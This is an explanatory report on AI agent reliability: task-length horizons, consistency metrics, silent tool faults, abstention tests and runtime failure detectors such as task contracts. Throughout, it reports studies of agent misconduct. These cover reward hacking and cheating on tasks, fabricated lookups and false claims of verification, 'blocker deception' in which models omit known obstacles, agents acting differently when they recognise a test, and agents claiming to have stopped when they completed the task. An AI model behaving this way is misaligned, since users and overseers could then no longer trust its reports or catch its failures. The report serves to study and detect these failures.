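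Wang and colleagues collect other evidence that is harder to interpret. In one coding agent that used GPT-4, a model from 2023, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Difficult files cause both the first failure and later ones, so this gap does not show that one failure caused the next. Comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task addresses part of this problem. In that comparison, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so.

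### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how task length affects success is the *time horizon* published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. To estimate the horizon, METR runs each model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of success against task length.

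Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, at about 12 hours, after METR corrected an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours. It also gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Several later models have no published horizon.

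Some older findings are therefore out of date. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) repeats METR's 2025 result that the best models succeeded on less than 10% of tasks that take people more than four hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon does far better. The absolute success rates in *Beyond pass@1* describe only the open-weight models tested, and Khanal and colleagues expected the leading proprietary models to be more reliable.

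The gap between 50% and 80% reliability has lasted longer. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and METR still finds that the two grow at similar rates. If that ratio holds for Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is two to three hours. Results on the longest tasks may also overstate the models' ability. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours because of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task.

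A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It never solved another third, and its results varied from run to run on the rest.

### The half-life model and its critics

The hospital needs to know about success rates far above 80%, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The alternative is to extrapolate from the 50% horizon, which requires an assumption about the hazard.

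Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that the hazard is constant for each minute of human working time. This is the pᴺ model with minutes in place of steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any success rate *p* follows directly:

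horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25. The 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most. In February 2026, Ord revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon.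 If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon is therefore 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under the half-life model.

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that its estimate of the 99% horizon is 20 times higher. He therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The hospital so far has no published horizon that can support a claim of 99.8% success.

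The hazard may fall only when averaged across tasks, not within any single task. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Averaged over both groups, success falls by 27% over the first hour of task length but by only 7% between four and five hours, because the tasks that survive longer are mostly the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull fit with *k* below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

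Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance of succeeding on both one-hour attempts should equal the chance of succeeding on the two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling hazards in any model. In the older release of the data, the results suggested rising hazards for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes.

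That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times each at both lengths tested. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Most of the effect for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in its input, though these added only 144 *tokens*, the word fragments that a model processes.

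The hazard also rose within the runs. If errors had been no more likely in the second half of the 48-step chain than in the first, the share of fully correct runs would have been about 50 percentage points higher. This is more direct evidence of faster-than-exponential decline than the horizon data, although it comes from small models doing arithmetic, not agents using tools.

When Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Khanal and colleagues similarly recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But if a long task has four parts that must all succeed, the chance of success is 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than the original 79.8%. If a perfect check followed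 each part and the agent could retry a failed part once, with an independent chance of success, the figure would rise to 98%.

The same approach can work over much longer runs. Wang and colleagues cite a system by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small pieces, checking each piece for errors and taking votes. Without correction, a system would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million per step to have an even chance of getting all million steps right.

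## How consistently current agents perform

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may fail on the same tasks in every run or on different ones each time. To distinguish these cases, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeatedly ran the same tasks with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen steeply.

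### The Princeton tests

The group used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes bookings in a database, and the evaluators compare the resulting database with the correct final state. The group kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

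Twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, cover four dimensions:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats and field names change, and when the instructions are in different words |
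| Predictability | Calibration of the agent's stated confidence, its AUROC, and its Brier score |
| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, and how severe the violations are when it does |

The Brier score used here is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 for that task.

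Under the protocol, each agent attempts each task five times with the same instructions. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher setting to do their best work. After each run, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the agent's steps for broken rules.

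Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. The group left safety out because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### Accuracy and reliability over time

Princeton's *Provider* page for Google allows a comparison of successive models:

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
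|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. While preparing the final version of the study, the group found that agents could access GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the task and on public websites. It blocked these routes, so older GAIA scores are not directly comparable with current ones.

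Reliability's improvement looks slight partly because it started closer to the top of its scale. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model tested, succeeded in only 20.5% of its τ-bench runs but still scored 0.70 for reliability. A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure has closed. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, which scores 79.5% and 0.89, accuracy on τ-bench closed 74% of that gap and reliability 63%. Reliability lags further behind on GAIA, where accuracy closed 61% of the gap from one Gemini Flash model to the other and reliability only 38%. GAIA's open-ended tasks are probably closer to unsupervised work than τ-bench's simulated airline desk, which has a fixed set of tools.

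### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose an agent tries five times to move a customer to an earlier flight and succeeds three times. The five runs make ten possible pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimated pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 30%. At least one of the five runs succeeded, but not all of them did, so the estimated pass@5 is 100% and the estimated pass^5 is zero.

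Outcome consistency is meant to put this kind of variation on a scale from 0 to 1, but the formula in the study's preprint did not work. It compared the sample variance of the outcomes with the largest variance possible at that success rate:

consistency = 1 − s² ÷ [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, 0.6 in the flight example, which makes the denominator 0.24. The sample variance s² divides the sum of the squared deviations by four instead of five, which gives 0.30. The score is 1 − 0.30/0.24, or −0.25. Any other mixed result also gives −0.25, because with five runs the sample variance is always 5/4 of the denominator. A task with five successes or five failures has no variance and scores 1.

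Princeton's *Methodology* page still gives the old formula and states that the group clipped results to the range from 0 to 1. As a result, any task on which some runs succeeded and others failed scored 0, whether the agent succeeded in three runs out of five or four. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The scores in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* range from 0.52 to 0.72 and seem to predate the correction. If they do, those agents gave mixed results on 28% to 48% of the tasks.

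Four readers reported the mistake, and the final paper uses (2p̂ − 1)² instead. A task with one or four successes in five runs now scores 0.36, and a task with two or three scores 0.04. The new score is smoother, but it slightly overstates agents' consistency when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, not 0.

A more serious problem is that the score still gives full marks for tasks the agent always fails. The τ-bench results show how much this matters. They are consistent with three runs of each of 26 tasks, not five, because GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. With three runs, a task with a two-to-one split scores 1/9. The outcome consistency of 0.829 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* therefore corresponds to 21 tasks with the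 same outcome in all three runs and 5 with a split, and the 0.761 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 19 and 7.

GPT-5.5 got the same result in all three runs on 21 of 26 tasks, only two more than Claude 3 Haiku after two years of progress. But GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 of its 21 tasks every time, whereas Claude 3 Haiku must have failed at least 16 of its 19 every time, because it succeeded in only 16 of its 78 runs. GPT-5.5's pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, is about 70%, and Claude 3 Haiku's is at most 12%. Similarly, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent ranked first for reliability and the least accurate agent, which answers 12.9% of questions correctly, both score 0.84 for outcome consistency. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60.

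Outcome consistency therefore needs to be read together with accuracy, or replaced by pass^k, which gives no credit for tasks that always fail. Outcome consistency is still somewhat useful, because people can take over the tasks an agent always fails if they can recognise them. But running the medication agent twice and comparing the lists would not expose a consistent failure, because both lists would contain the same error.

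Agents vary from run to run in their methods as well as their results. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for consistency in the mix of its actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. An agent that varies the order of its actions is harder to audit, though the variation isn't a fault in itself.

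### Rewording and tool failures

To test sensitivity to wording, the group had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On GAIA, the agents kept between 66% and 100% of their original accuracy. The top-ranked agent kept 77%, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Newer models generally do better. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%, compared with 69% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

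Some of the drop may come from the rewordings. GPT-4o was told to preserve all information, but the only filter the paper describes removed formatting debris and very short texts. If a rewording left out the unit required for the answer, the agent would fail because it was never told which unit to use. Rewording can also make a question easier. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version simply asks about Paris.

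Tool failures did much less damage. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the group injected faults into 20% of tool calls. But the published code suggests the test was milder than the 20% fault rate implies. After a fault, the software around the tool retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a failure in only about 2% of its calls.

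Nine in ten of these failures are also obvious, such as a timeout or a server error. Only 5% return incomplete data, the kind of fault that put apixaban back on the patient's list in the hospital example. An agent in this test would receive incomplete data about once in 1,000 calls. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional, visible outages, but they are little evidence of how agents handle silent faults.

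### Confidence in success

Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at recognising which runs will fail. On GAIA, the calibration score rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Between the two Pro models, AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72.

Overall reliability includes the Brier score but not AUROC, so it can rise even as agents get worse at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that states its true average success rate *a* for every task gets a Brier score of 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), even though it doesn't distinguish between tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79.2% accuracy, would have scored 0.84 this way. It actually scored 0.80, so its confidence ratings were less accurate than a constant "79%" would have been.

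The decline does not appear on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5's AUROC is 0.72, compared with 0.57 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customers' replies during the conversation may give an agent clues about whether it has succeeded. The open web offers fewer such clues, and a ward chart does not flag a wrong entry. The group had agents rate themselves because commercial models rarely expose their internal signals to users. Detectors with access to those signals, or to a separate source of evidence, could do better.

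### Measures from late 2026

The Princeton tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, and agents have become more capable since then. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the measure, reported a top score of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's Claude Opus 5.5. More than half of the projects still fall short, so a client would need to check the results. The index also doesn't show whether an agent that succeeds on a project would succeed on a second attempt.

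The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, records how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves. A task that an agent has only pretended to do can look finished, so cheating can cause silent failures that a success rate doesn't reveal. Nobody knows how these rates would carry over to hospital work, but even the lowest is four times the 0.2% of cases in which the medication agent is allowed to fail for any reason.

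### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests comes close to measuring failure rates as precisely as high-stakes work requires. Even if an agent answered all 165 GAIA questions correctly, the 3/*p* rule would support only a failure rate below 1.8% on similar questions, and that bound is nine times the hospital's limit. On τ-bench, a single task makes up almost 4% of the score.

The benchmarks also measure harm crudely. All 15 agents score at least 0.99 for safety on GAIA, but answering factual questions gives them few chances to do harm. On τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds are the most common violations, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 5.1%, a difference of one run in 78. The scoring gives the worst violations a weight of 1 and minor ones 0.25, so four minor violations count as much as one of the worst. In the aviation targets described earlier, the tolerated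 rates for major and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, with many harmless ones and a few catastrophic ones. Average severity over a few dozen tasks will usually miss the catastrophic ones.

The same paper would add recoverability and governability for systems that keep memories or act on the outside world. Recoverability is roughly whether the system can return to a sound state after an error, and governability is roughly whether people can keep it under control. The Princeton study covers neither, and it excludes deliberate attacks. It also tests each benchmark with a single harness, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another could give quite different results.

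### Whether higher accuracy would be enough

Separate reliability measures would become redundant if models became accurate enough, as some people argue, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for perfect accuracy and reply that current agents are far from it, but it also holds slightly below 100%. If the medication agent succeeded in 99.8% of cases, its outcome consistency and pass^5 would both be at least 0.99. If it claimed 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would be only 0.002.

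High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. An agent can succeed in 99.8% of cases with one chart system and fail far more often after an update. High accuracy also does not limit how severe the remaining failures are or show which runs contain them. At 99.8%, a hospital with 100,000 cases a year would still have 200 failures. If the agent's confidence carried no information about which cases failed, pharmacists who reviewed the 5,000 least confident cases would find about 10 of those failures.

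## Where failures begin and whether agents notice them

A runtime detector can prevent harm only if a run shows some sign of failure before the harm occurs. Benchmarks that score only outcomes do not show whether such signs exist or whether agents react to them. Researchers have studied both questions by reading failed runs closely and by planting faults and warnings in test tasks.

### A close reading of 95 failed runs

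Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents with different roles exchange messages. Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, supplied 88 of the runs, and a second collection supplied the other seven. Twenty-nine of the Who&When runs used Magentic-One, a fixed team directed by an orchestrator that included a web surfer and a coder. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new group of "experts" for each question.

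For each run, a separate copy of Anthropic's model Claude read the whole trajectory and filled in a form with 38 fields. It looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It then recorded how the resulting error spread, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, and how the agents responded. For every entry about a step, it had to cite a specific place in the trajectory so a reader could check the entry.

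Faults usually came early. In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the faulty output typically appeared after a further 67% of the run. In a 30-step medication case, 18% would be step 5 or 6, when the agent is still collecting records. Wang and colleagues cite a similar pattern in 1,794 coding-agent trajectories, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

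In 42% of the runs, the failure began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. Another 26% began with a fabrication, such as an agent claiming a lookup it never performed. Some agents passed a placeholder like "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which then reported success. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something in its input. Most of the rest involved faulty tools, defective instructions or poor handovers between agents. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the manager gave its group a garbled or substituted question, so the experts worked on the wrong task from the start.

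### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the fault occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

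An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31%. In 14 others, an agent expressed doubt but nobody followed up. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form.

The collections contain only failed runs, which makes it less surprising that no response succeeded. If agents had fully removed an error, the run would probably have succeeded, or Claude would have traced its failure to another fault. The agents did repair some errors. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and in 11 runs Claude placed the fault later than the human label. In most of those, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed because of another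 one.

The study therefore describes failed runs and cannot show how often agents catch their errors. It also has no successful runs for comparison. Those may contain apparent contradictions too, so a detector that flagged every contradiction might raise many false alarms. A reader who knows that a run failed can also find contradictions more easily than a detector checking the run partway through.

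Some failures began outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a text search of the raw logs, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement. A detector that reads only the agents' messages could miss such a crash, even though the log contains an explicit error.

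### Which controls might have helped

Claude also judged which controls would have detected each error and been able to act on it. More than one control could apply to a run, but Claude named only one as the most direct.

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 |
| A task contract that fixes goals and limits at the start | 67% | 17 |
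| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% | 17 |
| Rules for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Rules enforced while the agent runs | 32% | 3 |
| Tests of the output | 21% | 8 |

Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, because so many faults were fabrications. A system that refuses to store a claim without a source would immediately reject a lookup the agent had made up. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule.

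These figures are estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The 74% for an independent judge largely reflects the finding that evidence existed in 72% of runs, and a real judge might overlook that evidence as the agents did. In 34 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed, so catching the first might not have prevented the failure.

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether human readers would agree with Claude's annotations, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. They expect a human check to change some of the fault-type labels. They selected runs in batches, not at random, and left out the longest trajectories. In 92 runs, no agent changed anything in a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about irreversible harm. The findings that faults begin early and that evidence of them is present seem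 more secure than the ranking of controls, which depends on guesses about runs that never took place.

### Wrong values without an error message

The Princeton tests of tool failures used mostly visible faults, such as timeouts. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared visible faults with silent ones. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. Kraishan introduced a fault into one tool call per trial, except in control trials.

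Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, and a rejected parameter name. The fourth returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing, while the underlying data stayed correct. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

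Another model was given the tool's result and the agent's next message, but not whether there had been a fault, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its classification matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
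| A correct result | 26.8% |

The three visible faults call for different responses, but agents noticed each of them between 91% and 92% of the time. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of a result. The defective chart link in the hospital example produces no error message.

Because of the false alarms in the table's last row, the middle row may overstate how often agents noticed wrong values. If agents also raised unfounded problems in 26.8% of the trials with wrong values, they actually noticed only about 44% of those values. A detector that treated every reported problem as an alarm would also flag more than a quarter of correct results.

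Asking agents to be careful did not clearly help. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection rose by 0.6 points in one and 2.5 in the other, too little to distinguish from chance. In earlier work by Sun and colleagues, a short warning did improve detection, but they asked models to judge a single result, while Kraishan's models had to notice the problem in the middle of a task.

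Models that reason at length before answering reached the right end state about as often as their ordinary counterparts. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, and only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in noticing, so these results may not hold for reasoning models in general. All six models are well behind the current leaders, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

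Checking the final state of the environment would have missed many of the silent faults. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model and task, only slightly below the 63.3% match rate between two fault-free runs. The wrong value often affected only what the agent told the user. A hospital agent could similarly give a doctor the wrong kidney-function result without altering any record.

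### Warnings that agents saw and ignored

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to finish one and wrong to finish the other. In one pair, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a legal document. In the task where the agent should stop, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. An agent passes only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

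The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the tasks they should have stopped. They were no more cautious when a task would change data than when it only involved retrieving information.

In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only during the work, as a tool failure, conflicting evidence or a newly discovered risk. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop on these tasks, they had already received the warning in a tool result. When asked for protected content, GPT-5.4 repeated a "Confidential – Embargoed" label and then produced the text.

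Liu and colleagues planted the warnings themselves, so they didn't have to search for them in runs they already knew had failed. Their result supports Wang and colleagues' finding that agents often have the evidence but fail to act on it. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of warning. Models passed an average of 28% of those pairs, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. This suggests that agents may struggle with medication reconciliation, which consists largely of resolving conflicts between lists.

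The agents' final messages were sometimes misleading too. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it completed the task but claimed to have stopped. In another 17.8%, it stopped without clearly saying so, which could leave the user unaware that the work was unfinished.

### Unreported obstacles and shared work

More recent models also leave problems out of their reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

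According to the system card summary reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models knew about the obstacles. A model can therefore notice a problem and not tell the user. According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If it reports problems more fully in tests than in ordinary use, the tests understate how much it fails to tell users.

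Suppose the medication agent can't open a patient's allergy record and its final message doesn't mention this. The pharmacist would assume the agent had checked for allergies. The harness's log would still show the failed request, so a detector could find the omission by comparing the log with the message.

Adding more agents does not ensure that one of them will flag an error. In the 95 failed runs, agents rarely caught each other's errors. Something raised a flag in 29 of these runs. It was the erring agent or its orchestrator in 17, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3.

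### What a trajectory can reveal

Explicit errors are the easiest failures to find in a trajectory, but agents already notice most of them, so a detector could help more by checking for entries that conflict. If it compares the ward chart with the round notes, it can catch the apixaban error even if the agent reads both and does nothing.

Even when a fabrication contradicts nothing in the trajectory, the trajectory lacks evidence for it. For example, if the agent claims to have checked the allergy record but the trajectory contains no request for it, the claim is unsupported. A garbled task is harder to detect because every later step may be consistent with it. The detector would need to compare the task with the user's original request.

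A plausible wrong value goes unnoticed if nothing else in the trajectory contradicts it. If the medication agent never fetched the round notes, apixaban would look like any other current drug. In 27 of the 95 failed runs, Claude found no contradicting evidence before the failure. If the same share applied to the invented hospital's 700 harmful failures a year, a detector that caught every contradiction in time would still miss about 200, twenty times the hospital's limit. Some of those might be fabrications, which the detector could recognise because they have no source. To catch the rest, it would need information that the agent never collected, from a source that does not depend on the defective chart link.

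## How runtime failure detectors work

Detectors differ mainly in where they get their evidence. Developers can check an agent's actions against written rules, query the systems it acts on, have a second model read the trajectory, measure the agent's uncertainty, or train a predictor on past runs.

The apixaban case can serve as a test for all five. The faulty chart link has put the stopped drug on the agent's working list. Suppose the agent fetches the round notes at step 19, as before, but this time ignores the doctor's entry about the bleeding and drafts a discharge list that includes apixaban.

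### Rules checked before an action

The simplest detector is ordinary code that tests a condition on the proposed action and the trajectory so far. It can act as a guard and block the action, or send the agent an instruction. A *task contract* collects such conditions for a whole task. Preconditions must hold before an action, and postconditions must hold after it.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, wrote rules of this kind from failures they had observed on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In one failed run, the agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it answered and finished. The server then shut down together with the agent's session, so the benchmark's test found nothing running. The rule for this failure has three parts:

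- The *eligibility test* looks for phrases in the task description which show that a server must stay reachable.
- The *runtime condition* holds if the agent tries to finish without having launched the server outside its own session and checked it afterwards.
- The *action* tells the agent to do both.

Two of the rules block an action instead. In tasks that involve recovering a damaged database, for example, one rule blocks any command that could alter the database until the agent has copied it.

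An agent might improve simply because an interruption makes it look again. To test this, Agarwal and Jain compared five conditions on the 14 tasks their rules covered, with two attempts per task.

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| The rules | 17 (61%) |
| No intervention | 11 (39%) |
| Generic review text at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| A general instruction to verify the result | 11 (39%) |
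| A general instruction to reconsider | 12 (43%) |

The rules did 25 percentage points better than generic text at the same moments, but with so few tasks, this main comparison narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). The rules had a clearer effect on behaviour. Agents followed the intended procedure in 22 of the 24 attempts that a program could classify, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. Only 12 of those 22 attempts succeeded, since an agent can follow the correct procedure and still not find a solution.

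Agarwal and Jain also ran three GPT-5.6 models on 87 tasks, twice each. With the rules enforced, the share of tasks solved both times rose from 50.6% to 54.0% for the weakest model, from 55.2% to 60.9% for the middle one and from 64.4% to 73.6% for the strongest. The share that the strongest model solved at least once rose only from 86.2% to 87.4%, so the rules mainly helped it solve tasks more consistently that it could already solve. Agarwal and Jain developed the rules on this same benchmark, and new tasks may bring failures that the rules don't cover. They also co-founded the company whose software enforces the rules.

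A rule costs almost nothing to run, but each intervention gives the agent more work. The strongest model's broad rules intervened in 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the total cost by 47.7%. The middle model's narrower rules intervened in 15 and raised it by 0.9%. People also have to write and revise the rules, and Agarwal and Jain went through 13 versions for the middle model alone.

Rules are good at catching obviously invalid actions. In *ToolGate* (2026), which attaches a contract to every tool, 8.4% of rejections were for parameters the model had invented, such as file identifiers, and another 6.3% were for tool calls that reported success but returned nothing useful. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) evaluates checks of this kind by how many of the actions they admit go silently wrong. A check that refused every action would score perfectly on this measure, so developers also have to count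 the sound actions it blocks. The paper assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to evade the check.

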